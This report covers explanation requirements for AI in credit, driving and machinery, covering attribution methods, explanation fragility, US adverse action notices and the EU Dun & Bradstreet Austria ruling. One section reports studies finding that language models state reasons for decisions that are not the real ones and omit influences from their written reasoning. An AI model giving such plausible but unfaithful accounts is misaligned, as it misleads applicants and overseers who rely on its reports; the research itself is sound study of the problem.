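# Explanation requirements for AI in autonomous driving, industrial automation and finance, and why unreliable explanations undermine them

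## What an explanation of an AI decision is and how it can fail

An explanation of an AI decision is a statement, ranking, image or example that someone offers as the reason an AI system produced a given output. Banks, vehicle makers and machine builders use systems whose workings no person can follow from start to finish, and laws in each field require them to account for the results. Researchers in a field called explainable AI develop methods for producing explanations, and a smaller literature tests whether those explanations are true.

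Whether an explanation is good depends on who asks for it. When a bank's scoring model refuses a loan, the applicant wants to contest the refusal, correct a wrong entry in her file, or find out what to change before she applies again. When a driverless car brakes hard although the road ahead is empty, and the van behind runs into it, an investigator has to establish what happened and who is responsible, the engineers want to repair the software, and the authority that approved the vehicle wants to know whether the approval should stand. When a sensor in a factory halts a press although nobody is near it, the technician needs to know whether to clean a lens, replace the sensor or leave the press switched off. The sensor and its software are a safety component, meaning a part that performs a safety function and whose failure endangers people.

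Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wrote that explanations should help the person affected understand the decision, contest it, and learn what would change the result next time. These aims suit the borrower but hardly apply to the technician. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, drew a distinction that applies more widely, between cooperative settings, where the supplier and the recipient of an explanation want the same thing, and adversarial ones, where their interests conflict. The technician and the machine builder usually want the same thing, but a bank that expects a challenge has a reason to prefer explanations that are hard to challenge. The same people can also move from one setting to the other. For example, once the press has injured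 somebody, its builder has something to lose from a candid answer.

### Models that people can read, and explanations computed afterwards

Some models need no separate explanation. If a lender adds 20 points for a steady job and subtracts 15 for a missed payment, it can show the applicant its table of points. It could also show a short decision tree. A post-hoc explanation is computed after the decision, for a model too complex to read directly.

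Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explanations of this kind must be wrong somewhere. Her reasoning depends on fidelity, or how closely an explanation matches what the model does. An explanation with perfect fidelity would be the model itself, so nobody would need the original. If explanations agree with the model 90% of the time, they are wrong 10% of the time, and a person given only one cannot tell whether it is wrong.

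An explanation can predict a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model calculates them. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so an explanation based on race could predict the model's outputs fairly well, even though the model never uses race.

Rudin recommends readable models for high-stakes decisions. She reports that on structured data with meaningful columns they usually perform as well as complex ones. Her example is a rule list that uses only age and past crimes but matched COMPAS, a proprietary rearrest-prediction tool with more than 130 inputs. In *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) are more willing to let a bank use a less explainable model if it performs better and the bank manages the risks. Rudin's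 advice applies more strongly to lenders than to car makers, because credit files are the kind of structured data she describes. She concedes that deep learning brought large gains on camera images, though she thinks designers can build some readability into those models.

### The main kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each input a share of the output. If the average credit score is 600 and an applicant gets 540, an attribution might assign −45 to missed payments, −25 to a short employment history and +10 to income.

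The Shapley value is a feature attribution with its origin in game theory. Imagine revealing an applicant's details one at a time and noting how far the expected score moves at each step. The steps depend on the order, since a low income may matter a great deal at the start and very little once the debts are on the table. The Shapley value averages an input's step over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

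- $F$ is the full set of inputs, and $i$ is the input that receives the share $\phi_i$.
- $S$ is any group of the other inputs, from none of them to all of them. The sum runs over every such group.
- $v(S)$ is the output to expect from someone who knows only the inputs in $S$. The square bracket is therefore the change that input $i$ brings when it joins that group.
- The fraction is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. There are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the inputs before it, $(|F|-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange those after it, and $|F|!$ orders altogether. With three inputs, the weight is 1/3 when $i$ comes first, 1/3 when it comes last, and 1/6 for each of the two ways it can come second.

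*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the software that estimates these values. Estimation is necessary because 30 inputs already form more than a billion groups. The shares and the starting average add up exactly to the model's output. Lundberg and Lee showed that no other additive attribution has this property while also giving absent inputs nothing and never reducing an input's share when its contribution rises in a revised model.

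This uniqueness holds only once someone has defined $v(S)$. An expected output must be averaged over a set of people or cases, called the reference group, and changing that group changes the shares. To reduce computation, SHAP can also treat the inputs as unrelated, even though inputs such as income and debt are related.

LIME explains one output of a model by fitting a simple model to slightly altered copies of the input. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed a version that removes random parts of the input, records the model's output for each altered copy, gives the most weight to the copies closest to the original, and fits a weighted sum to the results. For a model that diagnoses flu, LIME might list sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

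They also applied LIME to a classifier that distinguished Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with 94% accuracy. LIME revealed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which has no bearing on religion but appeared in 22% of the training examples, nearly all of them atheist. The explanation was useful in this cooperative setting. But Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case being explained, there may be no weighted sum that represents it faithfully.

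A saliency map is an image that marks the pixels said to have mattered most. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) calculated how much a tiny change in each pixel would alter the score for a given class, and drew the pixels with the largest effect brightest. After the car's sudden stop, such a map might highlight a poster of a pedestrian. It would show where the poster was, but not how the network used that part of the image. Rudin gives the example of a photograph of a dog for which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

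A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. In the standard example from Wachter and colleagues, a bank refuses a loan to someone earning £30,000 and tells them that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. Producing this explanation doesn't require examining the model's internals. Usually several such changes exist, perhaps a smaller loan or one fewer debt, and someone has to choose which to tell the applicant about.

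Language models add a newer kind of explanation, in which the model writes the reason for its own decision, such as "I declined this application because the income does not cover the repayments." This reads like a first-hand account, but *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same process generates both the prediction and the explanation, without access to information about how the prediction was made. Researchers therefore distinguish plausible explanations, which sound reasonable to people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect the decision process.

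### Records and safety cases

Much of what investigators and approval authorities need is a record or a safety case, not an explanation. A record is a log of what the system sensed and did. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driver. In a vehicle with an ADS, a dedicated recorder, which regulators call the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), keeps the safety-relevant data. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe.

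In the braking car example, the record might contain the time, the speed, the moment the brakes came on and the fact that the ADS was in control. The explanation might be the saliency map with the bright poster. The safety case would be the argument that needless hard braking is rare enough to be acceptable, supported by test drives and simulations. An investigator can check the record against skid marks or another driver's camera, but no such outside evidence exists for a saliency map. Even a perfect record, though, may establish that the system classified something as a pedestrian without showing why.

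Laws on vehicles and machines mostly require records and safety cases, while duties to give an individual reasons come mainly from credit and data protection law. Bordt and colleagues similarly doubted that an early draft of the EU's AI Act imposed a duty to explain, as computer scientists use the term. The draft called for logs, technical documentation and enough transparency for users to interpret the output.

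### Explanation fragility

Explanation fragility is the tendency of an explanation to change, or to be changeable, while the decision stays the same. In the notation of Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, $f$ is the model, $g$ the explanation method, and $x'$ a slightly altered copy of the input $x$. The explanation is fragile when

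$$f(x) \approx f(x') \quad \text{but} \quad g(f,x) \neq g(f,x').$$

For many methods, this happens because a prediction resembles height on a hillside and an attribution resembles slope. One step across a ridge barely changes the height but reverses the slope. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the same geometry in a common type of neural network, whose output surface consists of flat facets. The attribution is constant on each facet and jumps at the edges. A purely linear model avoids this problem because its slope is the same everywhere. Images are especially vulnerable because tiny changes to thousands of pixels add up.

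Some of this instability is accidental. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, took 512 correctly classified photographs and randomly raised or lowered every pixel value slightly. The labels stayed the same, but at one noise level, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels remained in the top 1,000. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, found similar changes in explanations when they added noise to a handwritten digit, with LIME among the worst affected methods. Their most striking pair of images had nearly identical predictions (0.7308 and 0.7307) and very different saliency maps, but it came from a deliberate search for the worst case, so it doesn't show how often such changes happen by accident. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues include instability in their list of limits for bank supervisors.

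An unstable explanation can still be true, however. Ghorbani and colleagues stressed that a saliency map can be correct both before and after the change, in which case the network itself is fragile. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a decision tree that sends inputs of 2.99 and 3.01 down different branches, where the true reasons for the two results may have nothing in common. Sometimes an auditor needs to find such a difference. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) imagine two loan applicants who are identical except for their protected group, such as race or sex. The model approves both but penalises debt more heavily for one of them. Smoothing the explanations until they matched would hide the bias.

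Stability alone does not prove that an explanation reflects the model, either. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random numbers. Saliency maps from Guided Backpropagation hardly changed, because they depended on the image and not on the model. Maps from other methods, including the plain gradient, did change.

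### Who might manipulate an explanation

Manipulation differs from accident because somebody chooses the change for its effect on the explanation. An outsider can do this by altering the input. Ghorbani and colleagues altered a photograph of a trailer truck too slightly for anyone to notice. The model still classified it as a trailer truck, but the bright area of the saliency map moved to a cloud above the truck. An outsider gains little from this in lending, where an applicant wants to change the decision rather than the reason given for it. It matters more where people act on the explanation itself, as a doctor might when choosing where to take a biopsy.

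The firm that supplies an explanation can manipulate it, because the firm controls the model, the explanation method and the reference group, and decides which result to send out. It could train a model that discriminates against real applicants but still produces innocent-looking LIME and SHAP results. It could also leave the model unchanged and pick the most convenient of several defensible explanations, which Bordt and colleagues consider practically undetectable. They conclude that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable in adversarial settings. Wachter and colleagues had been more hopeful, arguing that counterfactuals would give people grounds to contest decisions, but much depends on who picks the counterfactual. A firm could truthfully tell an applicant that another £15,000 of income would have secured the loan, and this could still draw her attention away from the factor she would have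 disputed.

With language models the problem can arise without any manipulator, because the stated reasons may not be the real ones. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested this on models that chose between short profiles of films or people to answer a question, then named a fact that they said a rejected profile lacked. He added that fact to the profile and asked again. In 387 trials with three small open models, adding the fact made the model switch to the rejected profile more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did. Cases where only the named fact worked outnumbered cases where only the irrelevant sentence worked by about 3.6 to 1. A repeat with three other models did not reproduce the effect. About 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile already contained the fact.

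Models did better in other tests. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' written reasons helped a second model predict their behaviour, and the best models' reasons corrected roughly a third of its wrong predictions. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to propose an edit that would change their own answer, and the share of edits that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. The earlier study found no clear trend with size among proprietary models, so larger models won't necessarily solve the problem. Even the favourable results are averages, so they don't show whether the explanation in a particular applicant's refusal letter is reliable.

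An omission in an explanation is harder to catch than a false statement. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) presents a method for finding influences that shift a model's decisions but never appear in its written reasoning. In one test, language models act as loan officers and decide on 2,500 synthetic applications. In another, they screen job candidates, and there the method detected influences that the models had not mentioned.

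## Reasons for refused credit in the United States

A US lender that refuses an applicant must tell her why, and it breaks this rule if it leaves out a main reason or gives a false one. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a civil rights law against discrimination in lending, and from Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules under that Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, writes and interprets Regulation B. Lenders give their reasons in an adverse action notice, which they must also give to people whose existing credit they cut or close.

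### What the notice must contain

The regulation, reproduced in the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, gives a lender 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of a refusal. The lender can either give its reasons then or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. A lender can't just write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or missed the passing score.

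The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must disclose a principal reason even if it looks odd, such as the age of the applicant's car. If one item, such as a bankruptcy, triggers an automatic refusal, the notice must name it. If the applicant passes the scoring model but a loan officer then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from the officer's review. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough.

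Neither the regulation nor the commentary defines "principal" or sets a measure of accuracy. The commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. This works well enough for a scorecard with ten entries, but with several hundred inputs, four reasons might account for only a small part of an applicant's shortfall. It is then unclear when a fifth reason counts as principal and the lender must disclose it.

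The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which governs the files that credit bureaus keep on people, imposes a separate duty. It applies to anyone who acts against a person because of such a file, including landlords, insurers and employers. If they used a credit score, they must disclose it and list, in order of importance, up to four "key factors" that lowered it, or five if one is the number of recent inquiries into the person's file.

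The key factors behind a credit score may differ from the principal reasons for a lender's decision. Suppose a bank feeds a bureau's credit score into its own model together with data from an applicant's current account, and refuses her mainly because the account is often overdrawn. The key factors might be old missed payments and a short credit history. Those factors would be accurate, but she would not learn from them that the overdrafts were the main reason for the refusal. Under the commentary, disclosing the key factors therefore does not satisfy the ECOA duty.

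### What the notices are for

FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) identifies three aims in the legislative history and later policy debates. FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre, drew up the framework with large banks, so it is better evidence of what those banks consider good practice than of what lenders in general do.

One aim of requiring lenders to state their reasons for refusing credit is to discourage discrimination, since the requirement makes it harder to act on forbidden reasons. Another is to help applicants find errors. An applicant who is told she defaulted on a student loan, but never had one, knows what to dispute. The third aim is to educate applicants. *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, in Consumer Compliance Outlook, quotes a passage from the 1976 legislative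 history which says that applicants benefit from learning, for example, that they changed jobs too recently or already owe too much.

The aims of helping applicants spot errors and helping them improve their credit can conflict. FinRegLab gives the example of a notice that cites 90-day delinquencies on mortgage loans. The recipient could use this detail to spot a mistake, but she might also pay the mortgage first and fall behind on her credit cards, when a serious delinquency on a card would probably hurt her score just as much. Some lenders therefore prefer "recent delinquencies on credit accounts". She can't do anything to change some other reasons, such as a bankruptcy, which stays on a credit report for years. The lender must still disclose the bankruptcy if it was a principal reason for the refusal, and she can at least check that it is hers.

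### The law after the changes of 2025 and 2026

The CFPB issued two circulars on how these duties apply to complex algorithms. In 2022 it clarified that a lender must give specific reasons even when it doesn't understand its own model well enough to do so. In the 2023 circular, also published in the Federal Register (CFPB, 2024), it clarified that a lender may not tick the closest item on Regulation B's checklist of sample reasons if that item isn't the real reason.

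The 2023 circular also gave examples. If a model refuses an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate explanation, even if the lender believes that profession matters because of future income. If a lender cuts a credit line because of where the customer shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the notice might have to name the type of shop or goods. The CFPB illustrated this practice with a 2008 Federal Trade Commission complaint, which alleged that the card company CompuCredit limited customers' credit lines based on behaviour that included spending at pawn shops and night clubs. It did not cite the complaint as a precedent on how to word a notice.

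The CFPB withdrew 67 documents on 12 May 2025, including both circulars (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). According to the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, the agency objected to informal guidance in general and did not criticise any particular interpretation (NCLC, 2025). The Act, the regulation and the official commentary did not change.

The rule against ticking the closest listed reason survives the withdrawal, because the circular was quoting Regulation B's own appendix. The regulation also has no exemption for complex models. FinRegLab's framework, published eleven months after the withdrawal, still treats it as a requirement that reasons not be so broad or vague that they obscure what drove the model. Lenders and applicants have lost the agency's published view on cases like the profession and the pawn shop. A court could reach the same view from the words "accurately describe",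 but an applicant would have to persuade it.

The CFPB then amended Regulation B in a final rule of 22 April 2026. The rule removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful if it harmed one group more than others without adequate justification, even unintentionally. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* opposes the rule but lists the adverse action notices among the parts that "remain untouched".

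The notices may still be less useful to some of the people who receive them. Suppose a notice cites a woman's profession, and most people in that profession are women. Before the change, she could have used the notice as a starting point for an ECOA claim without showing that the lender meant to disadvantage women. Under the amended regulation, she has to show intent. The Fair Housing Act still allows claims based on effects for mortgages, and so do some state laws. A further rule, of 1 May 2026, removed the reasons for denial from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*), so outsiders will have less data for finding patterns in those reasons.

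The April rule took effect on 21 July 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations have sued to overturn it, but according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, they did not ask the court to suspend it in the meantime. Written arguments in the case continue until 12 January 2027. Bank regulators and state attorneys general, not only the CFPB, can enforce the notice requirements.

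### From the model to the letter

FinRegLab gives the example of an applicant with missed card payments, cards charged to their limit and a recent bankruptcy. Before the bank can write to her with its reasons for refusing credit, it has to choose an attribution method, which is a way to estimate how much each input contributed to the decision. This was fairly simple with older scoring models because the weight of each input was visible. A machine learning model might count high card balances heavily only when the applicant has also missed payments, so no input has a separate weight.

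Some lenders first tried to get round this by training a second, simpler model, called a proxy, to predict the first model's outputs, and then taking the reasons from the proxy. FinRegLab reports wide agreement that this method is too inaccurate, and advises against using it for notices. As in Rudin's rearrest example, a proxy can match the original model's outputs while relying on different inputs. Credit models often learn that people who use very little of their available credit, or nearly all of it, are riskier than those who use a moderate amount. A linear proxy can only fit a straight line to this pattern. If that line shows risk rising with credit use, the proxy will treat a light user's low use as reducing her risk, even though the original model treated it as increasing her risk.

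Lenders increasingly use Shapley values instead, usually in a version suited to the type of model. For models that combine decision trees, many use a variant of SHAP called the Interventional Tree Explainer, which research suggests is more accurate for trees than the faster default. For neural networks, they tend to use Integrated Gradients, a related method for smooth functions. Some have begun to use Owen values, which group inputs and so work better when inputs are similar. A lender that accepts the software's defaults may get a less accurate ranking with no sign of a problem.

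The lender also has to choose a reference group, and this choice can change which reasons rank highest. The commentary gives two options, applicants who scored at or just above the passing mark and all applicants, and allows any method with substantially similar results. Some lenders compare the applicant with the highest possible score. By default, many SHAP tools use a random sample of the data used to build the model. Many lenders replace that sample with approved applicants, because the notice is supposed to explain a refusal.

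The attribution for FinRegLab's applicant, compared with approved borrowers, looks like this. Positive values count against her.

| Input | Her value | Shapley value | Reason code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank card delinquencies, last 30 days | 2 | 0.20 | Recent card delinquencies |
| Retail card delinquencies, last 30 days | 1 | 0.20 | Recent card delinquencies |
| Bank card delinquencies, last 90 days | 6 | 0.15 | Recent card delinquencies |
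| Retail card delinquencies, last 90 days | 3 | 0.15 | Recent card delinquencies |
| Share of revolving credit in use today | 101% | 0.10 | Credit utilization too high |
| Total unsecured debt | $124,057.99 | 0.10 | Unsecured balances too high |
| Bankruptcies, last 5 years | 1 | 0.10 | Recent bankruptcies |
| Average share of revolving credit in use, last 6 months | 99% | 0.10 | Credit utilization too high |

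If the bank took the top four rows, her letter would give four versions of the same reason. Banks therefore map each input to a reason code and add up the values within each code. Delinquencies then total 0.7, utilization 0.2, and unsecured balances and bankruptcy 0.1 each, and all four codes fit in the letter. Banks can do this because Shapley values keep their meaning when summed, unlike the values from some other attribution methods.

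Grouping inputs may also make explanations less fragile. When a model has many near-copies of one input, it can spread the weight among them differently each time the bank retrains it, even though its decisions hardly change. The group's total weight should change less than the weights of the individual inputs. FinRegLab says research on this is still under way.

But the way inputs are grouped also affects the ranking. Suppose the bank had separate codes for bank cards and retail cards. Each would score 0.35, and they would take the first two places. Utilization would come third, and unsecured balances and bankruptcy would tie for fourth. A letter with four reasons would omit one of those two, although neither the model nor the applicant had changed. Adding up scores within a group can also hide reasons. If one balance figure counts 0.3 against an applicant and another in the same group counts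 0.3 in her favor, the group scores zero and she hears about neither. FinRegLab warns that correlation alone does not justify grouping two inputs.

The bank then sorts the codes and keeps the top four or five. It must also account for any rules that operate outside the model. In the example, bankruptcy ties for last and could easily be dropped if there were more reasons. But if the bank refuses everyone with a recent bankruptcy, whatever their score, it must disclose bankruptcy as the reason. An attribution computed on the model alone would not include this rule.

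The last step is wording the reasons, and even an accurate ranking can lead to a false statement. For example, "credit usage too high" is wrong for a light user whom the model marked down for using too little. To find such cases, lenders plot how the model's prediction changes with an input. They can then write a separate reason for each end of the range, or constrain the model so that increasing the input can move predicted risk in only one direction. The constraint makes the letter simpler but can make the predictions worse, because the model may miss real risk at one end. The commentary also allows lenders to leave out the direction, but an applicant given the reason "number of credit lines" cannot tell whether she has too many or too few.

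A high debt-to-income ratio may also result from either large debts or a low income, and the two figures often come from different sources, so an applicant who suspects an error needs to know which to check. "Poor credit history" is too vague to help someone with a long file, and "Score component PQR below threshold" means nothing to people outside the bank. Regulation B's sample list of reasons is decades old, short and general. Some lenders have asked the CFPB to expand it, while others worry that standard phrases would discourage the use of new kinds of data.

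### Testing whether the reasons are right

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023) compared the tools that produce these attributions. The study, carried out with FinRegLab at Stanford's business school, updated research from April 2022. It covered tools from seven companies (Arthur, H2O.ai, Fiddler, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI) and several open-source ones, on a range of credit models. In the central test, a perturbation test, the researchers changed the inputs that a tool had identified as important and measured how far and in which direction the applicant's score moved. If a tool attributes a refusal to missed payments but removing them barely changes the score, the tool has probably identified the wrong reason.

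Only some of the tools reliably found the inputs that mattered to the model's prediction for an individual. Many of the tools that relied on SHAP did well. FinRegLab considers this consistent with other research, in which a tool's performance depends partly on what it is used for and partly on how it is implemented. The result supports SHAP as a starting point, but a lender can't assume that its own set-up works because a SHAP tool did well in the study.

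FinRegLab's framework adapts the test to whole reason codes. The bank picks someone at random from its best applicants, copies that person's values for every input behind one reason into the refused applicant's file, and runs the model again. In the example, the refused applicant's card delinquencies all drop to zero. Her predicted risk falls, the delinquency reason disappears, and utilization becomes the top reason, at 0.23. The bank repeats this with other good applicants to get an average and a margin of error, then tests each of the other reasons the same way.

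The change in her score is stronger evidence than the disappearance of the reason, because the model computes the score without the attribution method, which is what the bank is trying to check. The bank can also test reasons that the letter left out. If changing one of those improves her score more than changing a listed reason does, the ranking has probably missed something important.

FinRegLab concedes that the test does not provide perfect ground truth, since inputs in different groups can be related. Copying all the values behind a reason from one real person keeps those values consistent with each other, but not with the rest of the applicant's file. The altered applicant has a clean recent payment record but also cards over their limit and a bankruptcy, and the model's training data may include few people like her.

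The test also doesn't check the wording of the letter. A bank could identify the right inputs, confirm that they moved the score, and still describe them in a way that misleads the reader. It could find this out by trying its letters on customers, but FinRegLab reports that such testing appears to be relatively rare.

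## The European right to an explanation and the Dun &amp; Bradstreet Austria case

In the European Union, people usually have to ask for an explanation of an automated decision, whereas a US lender has to send its reasons with a refusal or offer to supply them. The right to an explanation comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how organisations use information about people, so it covers phone companies, landlords and employers as well as lenders.

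Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions, for example when the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. In these cases, they can still demand that a human step in, give their own view and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use their data, must provide it.

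Lawyers disagreed for years about whether these articles gave anyone a right to have an individual decision explained. The GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in recital 71, part of the preamble, which guides interpretation but is not binding by itself. The Court of Justice of the EU settled the question on 27 February 2025, in a dispute about a mobile phone contract.

### Years of litigation over a €10 contract

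*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the EU, concerns a customer referred to as CK. An Austrian mobile operator refused to conclude or extend a contract with CK that would have cost €10 a month. It relied on an automated credit assessment from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells such assessments.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the assessment. The company challenged the order, arguing that a trade secret protected anything it had not already told her. The Federal Administrative Court ruled against it on 23 October 2019. Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that it reached her score by giving certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the court found that she could not work out from this how it had reached the score.

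That ruling became final, but the City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that Dun & Bradstreet had already done enough, although the company had told CK nothing new since the ruling. She sued again. The Administrative Court in Vienna had to specify what the company must hand over, and in February 2022 it referred the question to the Court of Justice. The Court put the case on hold for 14 months because of SCHUFA, another dispute about credit scores. It answered more than five years after CK's victory.

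### The score she saw and the score that counted

The Vienna court had also noticed that the information Dun & Bradstreet sent CK contradicted its actual profiling of her, a more serious problem than vagueness. The information, including a score, showed very good credit standing, but the profiling had rated her as not creditworthy, even for €10 a month. CK could hardly contest the refusal using that information, because on those figures she should have got the contract.

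The Court of Justice did not establish whether the two results differed, or why, because finding the facts is the national court's job. It told the Vienna court how to deal with any discrepancy. If Dun & Bradstreet had never given CK the profile it produced for the operator, she could demand it, because it is personal data about her. An accurate explanation of the favourable score it sent her would not be enough, because the company would also have to explain why its "actual" result differed and what procedure and principles it had used to reach that result.

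The Vienna court had wanted to go further. It asked whether information is "meaningful" only if the recipient can verify that the decision really rested on it. Its expert had drawn up a list of what CK should get:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value she received for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value

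The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. She could then have checked whether the rule had produced consistent results for other people.

The Court did not adopt this list. It confirmed that Article 15 lets people check whether their personal data are correct, but it gave them no separate right to test an explanation against the scoring system. CK could find out if the company had her address wrong, but she could not check for herself whether her address had affected the score as the company claimed.

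### What the company has to explain

The Court first considered the word "meaningful", which differs between the official languages of the GDPR. The Dutch and Portuguese versions use words for "useful", the Romanian version uses a word for "relevant", and the German and English versions suggest information that is both intelligible and of some value. The Court decided that these meanings complement one another. For "logic", the Czech and Polish versions use words for "procedure" and "principles", and the Court adopted both. It held that a person can demand a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to obtain a specific result.

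The Court inferred this mainly from the purpose of the right, since people who don't understand the reasons for a decision can't contest it effectively. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to meet the standard.

Suppose a scoring company uses a customer's age, her address and the number of times she has moved. If it sends her an equation with a dozen coefficients, she has the whole procedure but probably can't tell what counted against her. She would understand a statement that the company weighs socio-demographic data equally, but would learn nothing from it about her own case. The company would do better to list the three kinds of data and tell her that she scored 480, that the operator required 500, and that she would have scored 515 if she had not moved three times in two years.

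That last statement is a counterfactual explanation. The Court accepted that, for profiling like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. But it left open which change to report. In the example, a different address might also have brought the customer over 500. The company must tell the customer that it used the address, because the Court requires that people can understand which of their data went into the decision. But it might still mention only the moves when explaining what would have changed the result.

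The Court also held that a complex system does not relieve the controller of its duty to explain. The CFPB took the same position in a 2022 circular, since withdrawn, but the Court's interpretation binds national courts.

For a complex model, the words "actually applied" in effect legally require an explanation to be faithful to the model, but the Court did not say how much error it would accept in a post-hoc explanation. That mattered less in CK's case because the two results contradicted each other.

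In a letter two weeks after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority told the trade association for the country's financial service providers to expect a high standard for explanations (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). It said that a general description of how credit scoring works would probably not be enough, and that companies had to address the individual's own case. It would apply the ruling immediately and could fine companies that failed to answer properly.

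### When the company claims a trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet had relied on an Austrian law that, as a rule, denied people access to their data if access would reveal a business secret. The Court held that EU law does not allow such a rule, because the customer's interest must be weighed against the company's in each case.

A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must now give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. Under the GDPR's preamble, secrecy is not a reason to tell the customer nothing. The authority's staff are bound by professional secrecy, and EU trade secrets law allows judges to restrict who sees documents or attends hearings.

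An authority might, for example, examine the full formula and decide that CK should receive only the factors and her own values. The Court described this review as a way to balance interests and did not require a test of accuracy. But an official with both the formula and the company's letter could compare them, which CK could not do. A&O Shearman's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, a law firm's commentary, points to the extra burden these reviews place on authorities.

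The Court of Justice of the EU interprets the law, but the national court decides the dispute, according to the Court of Justice's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). It was therefore up to the Vienna court to specify what CK should receive.

### When a credit score counts as a decision

The operator, not Dun & Bradstreet, refused CK's contract, so a credit bureau might argue that it had made no decision and had none to explain. The Court had rejected that argument in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, and had put CK's case on hold until it decided that one. SCHUFA had supplied a score to a bank that then refused a loan. When the applicant asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and maintained that its customers made the decisions.

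The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score draws strongly on it in deciding whether to deal with the person. Otherwise the applicant might not get an explanation from anyone, because the bureau could say it hadn't decided anything and the bank could say it didn't know how the score worked.

SCHUFA therefore determines who owes an explanation, and Dun & Bradstreet Austria determines what it must contain. Authorities have begun to apply the two rulings. *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, a post on the privacy law blog datenschutz notizen, reports that in September 2025 the Austrian authority prohibited the credit bureau KSV1870 from calculating and passing on scores about a complainant for use in automated decisions without the complainant's consent. An energy supplier had automatically refused the complainant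 a contract because of such a score. noyb, the privacy organisation that brought the complaint, reports that the decision also requires a comprehensible explanation.

However, people can use the right only if they can point to a decision, as Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), made clear on 11 June 2026. A mail-order company had looked up a man's score at a credit bureau in April 2019, and two years later he asked the bureau for his data. The authority and a lower court found that the bureau owed him an explanation because a poor score could lead retailers to refuse payment by invoice or instalments. The bureau appealed, asking whether it owed an explanation if it might "somehow, somewhere, at some point perhaps" have contributed to an automated decision.

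The Supreme Administrative Court annulled the lower court's ruling because the lower court had not established that the retailer made any particular decision about the man, or how such a decision had affected him. The lower court also could not rely on a general finding that scores are a decisive factor for the bureau's customers. An online shopper who isn't offered the option of paying later may never realise that there was a decision to ask about.

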